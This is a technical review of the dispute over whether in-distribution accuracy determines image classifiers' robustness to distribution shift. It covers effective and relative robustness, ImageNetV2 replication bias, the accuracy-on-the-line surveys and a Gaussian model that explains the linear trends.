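# Does in-distribution accuracy determine robustness? Model size, self-attention, augmentation and pretraining under distribution shift

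## The claim and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly. Developers usually measure accuracy on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. This is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which papers from 2020 often call IID accuracy, short for "independent and identically distributed". Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on pictures from another source or other conditions, such as a different camera or country. The difference between the two sets of data is a distribution shift. Accuracy usually drops under a shift, and researchers disagree about whether anything other than high ID accuracy helps a model keep more of it.

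Two papers from 2020 appear to disagree about whether in-distribution (IID) accuracy determines robustness. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) wrote that IID accuracy alone cannot "capture the full story of model robustness". They reported that larger models, self-attention, data augmentation and pretraining all improve robustness far more than their effect on IID accuracy would predict. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 trained models and found that most attempts to improve robustness have no benefit on real, unaltered images once IID accuracy is controlled for.

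The two statements concern different pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote theirs in a paragraph on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by computer with noise, blur, simulated fog and similar effects. Taori and colleagues also found that the methods brought substantial gains on such pictures. Their abstract names training on larger and more diverse datasets as the main exception to their negative finding, although even a thousand times more data left most of the loss in place. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that no method raised OOD performance much beyond what ID performance explained on DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs that they built to vary zoom, viewpoint and occlusion.

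Part of the disagreement also comes from wording. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a hypothesis they named *Only IID Accuracy Matters*, under which ID accuracy entirely determines robustness, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. They were responding to an early version of the Taori paper, posted in late 2019, which they read as suggesting that higher ID accuracy is the only reliable route to robustness. The 2020 version makes a claim about most methods of the time on the natural shifts then available, which is compatible with a counterexample on one test set. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy is a strong predictor of OOD accuracy but not a decisive one. The remaining dispute is about how often exceptions occur, on which shifts, and by what measure a result counts as an exception.

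### The test sets and the four methods

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. A synthetic shift is easy to specify exactly and apply to any picture. A natural shift may change lighting, scenery, camera and choice of object at once, in ways nobody has written down. Natural shifts are the kind that occur when a classifier is in use.

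Nearly all the image experiments in this dispute start from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The other test sets reuse some or all of these classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without further training.

| Test set | Contents | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Held-out photographs from the original collection | None (ID) |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected under the original ImageNet protocol | Natural |
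| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified; 200 classes | Natural, selected for difficulty |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, embroidery, origami and so on) of 200 classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings of the ImageNet classes | Natural |
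| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with 15 simulated corruptions, each at five severities | Synthetic |

"Natural" here describes the images, not how people selected them. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, while the researchers who built ImageNet-R deliberately collected them. When a test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, researchers compute ID accuracy on the same classes. For example, ImageNet-200 is ImageNet restricted to the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Results on ImageNet-C are often reported as mean corruption error (mCE), the average error across corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100 and lower scores are better.

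An intervention is any change to a model or its training that is meant to raise OOD accuracy. Four of them concern us here:

- Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts: a ResNet-152 has about 60 million, a ResNet-50 about 25.5 million.
- Self-attention modules let a network relate parts of a picture that lie far apart; Hendrycks and colleagues added small modules of this kind to convolutional networks, which otherwise build up from local patches.
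- Data augmentation adds altered versions of the training pictures, from simple pixel noise to the output of an image-to-image network whose internal weights someone has deliberately scrambled.
- Pretraining exposes the model to a large general collection, in one case about a billion Instagram images, before further training on the task itself, which is known as fine-tuning.

### Effective robustness

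To claim that a method improves robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicts, one must first know what OOD accuracy to expect from a given ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues show why with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate under the shift, but they want to call A more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for B. They call standard accuracy a confounder because a better classifier tends to do better on every test, so a rise in OOD accuracy may reflect only general improvement.

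They remove the confounder with a baseline that they fit separately for each shift. The fit uses only standard models, meaning networks that nobody designed for robustness and that learned from nothing but the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set. Each such model supplies one point on a graph, with ID accuracy along the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy along the vertical. The researchers rescale both accuracies, fit a straight line through the points, and convert the line back to ordinary percentages. The result is a function β. Given an ID accuracy, β returns the OOD accuracy one would expect from a standard model at that level. The effective robustness of a model f is then its distance above or below the expectation:

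ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Effective robustness, ρ, is 0 for a standard model on the line and positive for a model above it. In this dispute, "beyond" strictly means having positive effective robustness.

The rescaling uses the logit, which turns an accuracy p between 0 and 1 into a number anywhere on the number line:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On the logit scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. Steps near the top of the range count for more. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and adds 0.70, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because they found it gave the straightest trends. Other studies use the probit scale, which replaces the logit with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28). Both scales stretch the two ends of the range in much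 the same way. This helps straighten the trend, because points plotted as raw percentages tend to follow a curve, since no model can exceed 100% on either axis.

Taori's two models come without a baseline, so an invented one has to serve. Suppose that a shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every standard model. The odds are p / (1 − p), so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, on the logit scale, and the baseline is therefore a straight line of slope 1:

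logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 0.69

At an ID accuracy of 80%, the odds drop from 4 to 2, which gives β = 66.7%. At 90%, they drop from 9 to 4.5, which gives β = 81.8%. The table compares the two models with two standard models that lie exactly on the line.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Loss under the shift | β (expected OOD) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
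| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 81.8% | −5.8 points |
| Standard model at 80% | 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 66.7% | 0 |
| Standard model at 90% | 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 81.8% | 0 |

Under the shift, A does better than expected from its ID accuracy and B does worse, although B is the more accurate of the two. These results depend on the baseline. If the shift divided the odds of standard models by three instead of two, β would be 57.1% at an ID accuracy of 80% and 75% at 90%. A would then have ρ = +17.9 points and B would have ρ = +1.0, so B would move from below the line to just above it with no change in either of its accuracies. Effective robustness therefore compares a model with a particular population of models on a particular shift, and it is only as reliable as the baseline fit.

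Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts may follow other trends, and that the baseline may depend on properties besides ID accuracy, such as the architecture. They already had to change the procedure for ImageNet-A. Because its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes. For stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would miss this sharp bend and assign models positive or negative effective robustness merely because of their position relative to it, so they fitted the trend in two pieces that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

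Models with unusual training data pose a harder problem. The ImageNet test set is not in-distribution for a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures in the way it is for a standard model, and a set of cartoons and sculptures may not be out-of-distribution for that network at all. Both groups raise this doubt about the Instagram models' results on ImageNet-R. A later paper, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), focuses on this kind of comparison.

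### Relative robustness

A high ρ does not make an intervention worth using. An intervention can lift a model above the baseline line while lowering both of its accuracies, simply because the ID accuracy falls so far that the expectation falls with it. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has received the intervention with the same model f before it:

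τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

They say a useful intervention should have both positive ρ and positive τ. Their video tests show that one can be positive while the other is negative. ImageNet-Vid-Robust checks whether a classifier gives the right answer on every frame in a group of nearly identical neighbouring frames. On this test, variants of ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on pictures with tiny pixel changes computed to mislead the model) had an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points. On average, these variants were above the line but got more wrong answers than the plain ResNet-50.

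The definitions fit together in a way that helps in reading the literature. Writing each OOD accuracy as the baseline's expectation plus ρ gives

τ(f′) = [ β(acc_ID(f′)) − β(acc_ID(f)) ] + [ ρ(f′) − ρ(f) ]

The first bracket is the part of the change in OOD accuracy that the change in ID accuracy accounts for, and the second is the part beyond it. Suppose model B had been made from model A. With the halved-odds baseline, the first bracket contributes +15.2 points and the second −14.2 (computed from unrounded values), so τ is +1 point. A paper could truthfully report this as better accuracy under the shift, even though model B lost nearly all of the gain expected from its higher ID accuracy. Readers can't separate the two parts if a paper reports only τ or only a table of OOD accuracies, and Taori and colleagues complain that existing work typically argues for interventions in this way.

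### Why the choice of yardstick matters

Many papers on robustness report the ID–OOD gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, instead of ρ or τ. The gap doesn't use a baseline. *ConceptScope* (2025), a paper on bias in image datasets, describes measuring the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to a shifted set such as ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch as the typical way to evaluate robustness. The gap is easy to compute and has a natural target. Taori and colleagues point out that people reach similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal classifier should have almost no gap between them.

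The gap between a model's error rates on ordinary and shifted images can be a badly misleading measure of improvement. In the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues, a plain ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-200 and 63.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 points. Adversarial training reduced the gap to 43.5 points, the smallest for any intervention they list for the ResNet-50, but it raised the error on ImageNet-R to 68.6%. The gap narrowed only because the error on ImageNet-200 rose much more, from 7.9% to 25.1%. A model that guesses at random among the 200 classes has no gap, because it is right 0.5% of the time on both sets.

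Effective robustness (ρ) alone does not show that the adversarially trained model in the Hendrycks table is less accurate on ImageNet-R than the plain ResNet-50. If the baseline is a line of slope 1 on the logit scale that passes through the ResNet-50 (92.1% ID, 36.1% OOD), it predicts about 12.6% on ImageNet-R at the adversarially trained model's ID accuracy of 74.9%. The model scored 31.4%, so its ρ would be nearly +19 points. The slope is an assumption, but Taori and colleagues also measured a large positive ρ against their own baseline, +22.7 points on ImageNet-R, for another adversarially trained network with extra layers that remove noise from its internal features. The model in the Hendrycks table therefore probably keeps far more accuracy than a standard model with equally poor ID accuracy would. It is still a worse choice than the ResNet-50 for classifying renditions, as shown by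 its raw OOD accuracy and its τ of −4.7 points. Adversarial training does not always lower OOD accuracy, since the noise-removing network had a positive τ of 5.7 points.

The gap has a subtler fault, which bears directly on the dispute. It satisfies

gap(f) = [ acc_ID(f) − β(acc_ID(f)) ] − ρ(f)

and the bracket, the gap one expects of a standard model, itself changes with ID accuracy. In the invented example, a standard model at 80% has a gap of 13.3 points and one at 90% has a gap of 8.2, and both have ρ = 0. ID accuracy fixes OOD accuracy completely on that line, and yet the gap varies. When Hendrycks and colleagues write that the gap on ImageNet-R varies greatly and that this contradicts *Only IID Accuracy Matters*, the inference does not go through as it stands. They would need to show that models of similar ID accuracy differ under the shift, or that some models leave the line. Several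 of their comparisons do have that form, and those carry the weight of their argument.

Effective robustness is not the right measure for every purpose. A clinic choosing between two finished classifiers for pictures from its own scanner should compare their raw OOD accuracies on those pictures, and in Taori's example it should take B. The gap matters to someone who has only a laboratory figure and wants to know how far to trust it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention health care providers in Thailand whose classifiers for diabetic eye disease, tuned in the laboratory, did worse in the field. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method improves robustness beyond what a generally better classifier would achieve needs ρ, along with τ to check that the method has not just made the model worse at everything. A ρ of 0 means only that the model does as well under shift as its in-distribution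 accuracy predicts, and even a model with a positive ρ can lose accuracy. On ImageNetV2, one of the best performers in the Taori study, a network trained with the help of 300 million extra images, had a ρ of +1.1 points because it lost 7.5 points under the shift when the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6.

The terminology is still not settled. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, the fraction of ID accuracy retained under the shift. This ratio uses no baseline and has the same weakness as the gap. On the invented line, it rises from 0.83 to 0.91 as a standard model's ID accuracy improves from 80% to 90%. In the adversarial-training example, it rises from 0.39 to 0.42 while the model gets worse on both tests. To address this, the paper also compares models at equal ID accuracy, using checkpoints saved during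 training. This controls for ID accuracy without a fitted line, but only where two models reach the same ID accuracy.

The same problem arises outside image classification. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction models, rejects degradation alone as a measure because a weak predictor may lose little "simply because it had little to lose". It instead reports two scores, one relative to a naive predictor that has no information about the map or other road users, and one relative to the same model trained without the shift. Neither score is ρ, because neither includes a prediction from ID performance, so a model that improves on both may still do no better than its general accuracy would suggest.

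## Surveys of many trained models

The baseline for effective robustness is a line that comes from plotting many models together. One of the first large plots of this kind came from a study of adaptive overfitting. By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, and the reported accuracies might have been too high simply because people kept whatever happened to work on those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to look for this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes.

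### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class and selected those that showed it. At least ten workers judged every picture, and the share who selected it is the picture's selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly it shows its class. Every grid also included some original test pictures, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team drew ten new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

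Every model lost accuracy on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Their order hardly changed, however. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both ImageNet test sets and AlexNet 64th on both. A straight line summarised the ImageNet results well, even in plain percentages:

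acc_new = 1.11 · acc_original − 20.2

Each percentage point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Adaptive overfitting would be expected to produce a slope below 1, because later models that had gained their extra accuracy by fitting the old test images would gain less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could not exclude a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount, since that would not change the slope.

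They also drew two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

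All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr pictures, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. Models fell close to a line on each set, but the height of that line depends heavily on which pictures the researchers keep. ID accuracy therefore predicts how a model ranks against others much better than it predicts how much accuracy the model will lose on a new test set.

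### How much of the drop is an artefact

The original test pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in these measurements. The standard ImageNetV2 pictures averaged 0.73, so they should have been no harder, but models were nearly 12 percentage points less accurate on them. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies.

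Their analogy uses two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. To match the piles, someone flips each coin ten times and discards every fair coin that lands tails at least once. The remaining fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips. The Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins. ImageNet's pictures had already been screened and the candidates had not, so a high score from ten workers was more likely to be luck for a candidate than for an ImageNet picture.

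Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency, the share one would find by asking an unlimited number of workers. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, in ImageNet. If n workers judge each picture, matching on their noisy scores produces a blend:

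p_new(s) = n/(n+α+β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · p_Flickr(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new test set has the intended distribution and 29% looks like the unscreened pool. Adding workers reduces the 29%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

To test the explanation, the team asked 40 new workers about each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set, which had held a small lead, was now 4.5 points behind. The team also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' raw data with five workers per picture instead of ten. The loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

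They then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its pictures had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the 40-worker scores cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because those scores are somewhat noisy, they also applied the jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, which reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

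This affects how to interpret the accuracy drop more than it affects the dispute over effective robustness, because researchers fit the baseline to results on the same ImageNetV2 pictures. A difficulty that lowers the accuracy of all standard models therefore also lowers β and largely cancels out of ρ. This also suggests that ImageNetV2 is mostly a somewhat harder version of ImageNet. A close linear fit on such a mild shift is weak evidence about what happens when the country, camera or artistic style changes.

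### The testbed of 204 models

Taori and colleagues extended the exercise to several natural shifts, and to models that someone had built to be robust. They ran 204 trained ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic, and collected about a billion predictions. Their appendix lists 88 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 that learned from substantially more data. (The main text gives 78 standard models, which would make a total of only 194.)

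The line fit the standard models closely on most of the natural shifts. Its r², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.95 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It was 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust, a second video collection. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit mainly to the YTBB-Robust categories, which match ImageNet's classes poorly, and partly to the small size of the video sets.

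An r² of 1.00 is a rounded figure, and it leaves room for small differences between models. The accuracies in the testbed run from about 32% to 88% on ImageNet. Over so wide a range, a model can sit a point or two off the line without visibly affecting the fit. The appendix gives ρ on ImageNetV2 model by model, and a selection shows how the methods in this dispute fared:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
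|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | +0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | +0.27 |
| ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation modules | 77.6% | +0.08 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | −0.08 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), ImageNet only | 79.3% | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), a billion Instagram pictures first | 82.7% | +1.59 |
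| ResNet-101, 300 million pictures from Google's JFT collection first | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student, 300 million extra pictures | 88.3% | +1.11 |

Squeeze-and-excitation modules are a simple form of attention that reweights a network's internal channels. AugMix blends several altered copies of a training picture, and DeepAugment uses a scrambled image-to-image network.

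Model size makes no consistent difference to ρ here. ResNet-152 is 8.5 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and both lie within half a point of the line. The augmentation results are hard to interpret because differences of this size also occur between networks with no intervention. The appendix contains four ResNet-50s from different sources, all counted as standard, with ImageNet accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%. Their ρ ranges from −0.77 to +0.31. A one-point difference in ρ between two individual models is therefore not evidence that a method works.

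The largest values of ρ come from models trained on extra data, but they should be read alongside relative robustness. The ResNet-152 trained with 11,000 classes has the highest ρ on ImageNetV2 in the whole testbed, but is 2.1 points less accurate on ImageNet than the plain ResNet-152. With a slope of about 1.1, the lower ID accuracy reduces its expected accuracy under the shift by roughly 2.4 points, and its higher ρ offsets only 1.8 of them. It probably classifies slightly fewer ImageNetV2 pictures correctly than the plain network does. By the same arithmetic, the Instagram ResNeXt gains nearly 6 points over its ImageNet-only counterpart, about 2 of them beyond the baseline. Extra data improved both ρ and relative robustness for this network, though most of the gain came with higher ID accuracy.

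On other natural shifts, ρ can be much larger. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of +5.4 points and a τ of +6.3 on the YTBB-Robust frames. This was a real improvement by both measures, but it did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues report values of ρ up to 29.1 points for models trained with extra data and 11.2 for a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, though some other extra-data models had a ρ near or below zero. Their conclusion that interventions bring little or no benefit fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but is too broad for renditions, where results in their own appendix support Hendrycks and colleagues on at least one augmentation method.

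### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

The bend that required a two-piece baseline for ImageNet-A comes from how its makers filtered the pictures. They removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a network of that kind scores near zero whatever its general quality, and weaker networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Stronger networks get some of them right, and their accuracy climbs steeply from this artificially low start. With a different network as the filter, the bend would presumably have appeared elsewhere.

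Past the bend, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises much faster than accuracy on ImageNet, so a modest general improvement from a larger model looks like a large gain in robustness. However, ρ can still be zero when measured against the two-piece baseline. In the testbed, robustness interventions made little difference to ImageNet-A accuracy.

Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. SWAG, a test of common-sense inference, also excluded questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A test set built from one model's errors can be very hard for that model and similar ones but not for newer models.

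### Beyond ImageNet

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the linear pattern extends. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines alongside convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted accuracies on the probit scale. The table gives the quality of the linear fit for each pair of datasets:

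| Trained for | Tested under shift on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set of 2019 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet in the same ten classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another image benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
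| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Object poses in rendered scenes (YCB-Objects) | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 (FMoW-WILDS) | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera pictures (iWildCam-WILDS) | Cameras in new places | 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining; 0.536 without | 66; 63 |

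The satellite result extends the pattern to a shift that occurs in practice, where software trained on old images is used on new ones. The wildlife result is weaker because networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the points for the second group scatter widely. On other shifts, including tissue slides from a new hospital and some simulated noise, Miller and colleagues found no precise line.

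They also varied one thing at a time, which brings the survey closer to an experiment. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, they changed the settings for model size, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the optimisation algorithm. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the usual training images. Each change altered a model's accuracy, sometimes greatly, but the points stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99 in all three cases. The same held on CINIC-10, simulated fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

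These experiments are the best evidence in the surveys for the view that ID accuracy determines robustness. Using a larger network, training for longer or adding more images of the same kind raised OOD accuracy by about as much as the linear trend predicts. However, the experiments cover only changes within standard training, and adding images from the same source differs from training on a new, more varied source.

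Miller and colleagues turn the pattern into a conjecture that further experiments could refute. For certain shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNetV2, there are two fixed numbers a and b such that

| Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b) − acc_OOD | ≤ 0.01

for every model that learns by minimising its average error on the ID training set alone. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the probit. In words, a model's OOD accuracy never differs by more than one point from the value on the curve. The conjecture covers neither all shifts nor models with other training data, and its proposers say plainly that their experiments support it without proving it.

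The trend cannot hold for every classifier, because some simple constructions violate it. For example, a ten-class model that scores 90% ID and 81.8% OOD lies exactly on the invented halved-odds line of the previous section. If a coin flip decides, for each picture, whether to use the model's answer or a random guess, the mixture scores 50% ID and 45.9% OOD. A model on the line with 50% ID accuracy would score 33.3% OOD, so the mixture has a ρ of +12.6 points, although it is much worse than the original on both tests. Miller and colleagues suspected that some stronger conjecture holds for all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but had no satisfactory definition of "useful".

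### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Drawing the line for a new shift normally requires labelled OOD pictures, which users often lack. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoid this requirement by using the agreement between two networks, meaning the share of pictures to which both assign the same class. Measuring agreement requires no labels, because it doesn't matter whether the shared answer is right. They found that on shifts where accuracies follow a line, the agreement of pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

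The simplest form of the method measures how often many pairs of networks agree on ID pictures and on unlabelled OOD pictures, fits a line to the rescaled values, and uses that line to estimate each network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Suppose that pairs with 80% agreement on the ID pictures have 66.7% agreement on the shifted ones, and pairs with 90% have 81.8%. These values again lie on the halved-odds line, so a network with 85% ID accuracy should score about 73.9% under the shift.

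Such an estimate helps judge how much accuracy a trained classifier is likely to lose. It cannot be used to tell whether the classifier has effective robustness, because it assumes that the classifier lies on the line. Baek and colleagues found the pattern in neural networks but not in other kinds of classifier.

### The limits of surveys

A survey provides less independent evidence than its number of models suggests. The 1,060 models behind the CIFAR-10.1 result were trained on the same set of images, and many differ only in a setting or two. Recht and colleagues found that the convolutional networks in their study shared many errors on CIFAR-10, and suggested that the networks might be rather similar. Adding another thousand similar networks would make the line more precise but wouldn't show where a different kind of network would fall. The surveys also date from 2021 or earlier, so they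 can't establish how current vision models behave.

In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, most interventions appear in only a handful of models. Of the 86 models with a robustness intervention, 27 use the same one, a smoothing filter that makes networks less sensitive to small shifts of the image, and only three use DeepAugment. The testbed contains no vision transformers. Of the 30 models trained on extra data, 17 used data from two sources, Instagram and a public set of 100 million Flickr images. The claim that "most interventions" fail therefore depends partly on which networks people had published by 2020.

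The choice of standard models also affects ρ. Ten of the 88 use AutoAugment or RandAugment, two automated ways of choosing alterations to the training pictures, and 22 have squeeze-and-excitation modules, including the 16 EfficientNets. If these methods add robustness, part of their benefit is already in the baseline, so ρ understates it. The understatement is unlikely to be large on ImageNetV2, where the fit is close, but it could be larger on shifts where the points scatter more.

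Above all, a correlation across models does not give the effect of changing one model. The Instagram networks differ from the JFT network in training images, labels and architecture, and any of these could explain why ρ is positive for the Instagram networks and slightly negative for the JFT network. Taori and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing only variants of the ResNet-50. On the natural shifts between datasets, only variants trained with extra data had consistently positive ρ and τ, but the effect was small and some of these variants showed none. The variants still came from different groups with different training code. The four standard ResNet-50s show that such differences can change ρ by a point, which is about as large as most of these variants' effects on ImageNetV2.

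## Why the accuracies fall on a line

The surveys show that the accuracies fall on a line for many shifts, but not why. The reason matters for the dispute because, if the shift alone determines the line, hardly any change to a model can raise it above that line. If the line instead comes from something the tested models share, a sufficiently different model could depart from it.

### What the older bounds allow

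A branch of theory called domain adaptation relates a classifier's accuracy on its training distribution D to its accuracy on another distribution D′. Its guarantees typically have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d measures how far apart the distributions are. One choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one event.

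Such a bound limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't predict a line. The models that Recht and colleagues tested lost between 11 and 14 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least 0.14. Even if d is only 0.14, a model with 76% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 62% to 90% under the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that these bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when d is small, in which case the two accuracies must be nearly equal. In the surveys, OOD accuracy is highly predictable even though it is well below ID accuracy.

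The bound is loose because it must hold for every classifier, including one whose mistakes fall exactly on the pictures that the shift makes more common. A theory that predicts a line needs further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, states that low error on one distribution implies low error on another only if we assume some relation between the two.

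Recht and colleagues proposed an early explanation in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They supposed that both test sets mix easy and hard pictures, in different proportions. If a model's accuracy on the hard pictures is a linear function of its accuracy on the easy ones, so is its accuracy on either mixture, and the two test accuracies fall on a line. They offered this only as an illustration, and it derives one linear relation by assuming another. Their 2019 paper gave each picture a degree of hardness and each model a single level of skill, which produces a line on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real pictures.

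### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues instead specify how the data are generated. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on μ for one class and on −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total, θ·x, where θ is the list of weights.

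A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. For examples labelled +1, the sum has mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, and the other class is a mirror image, so

Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

The probit of the accuracy is thus the distance between the mean and the decision boundary, in units of noise.

The shift changes both the centres and the noise:

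μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The factor α moves the two classes closer together or further apart, and γ changes the amount of noise. Δ is a direction chosen at random in the d-dimensional space, and β sets how far the centres move along it. (This β is a fixed number, unrelated to the baseline function β used for effective robustness.) Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

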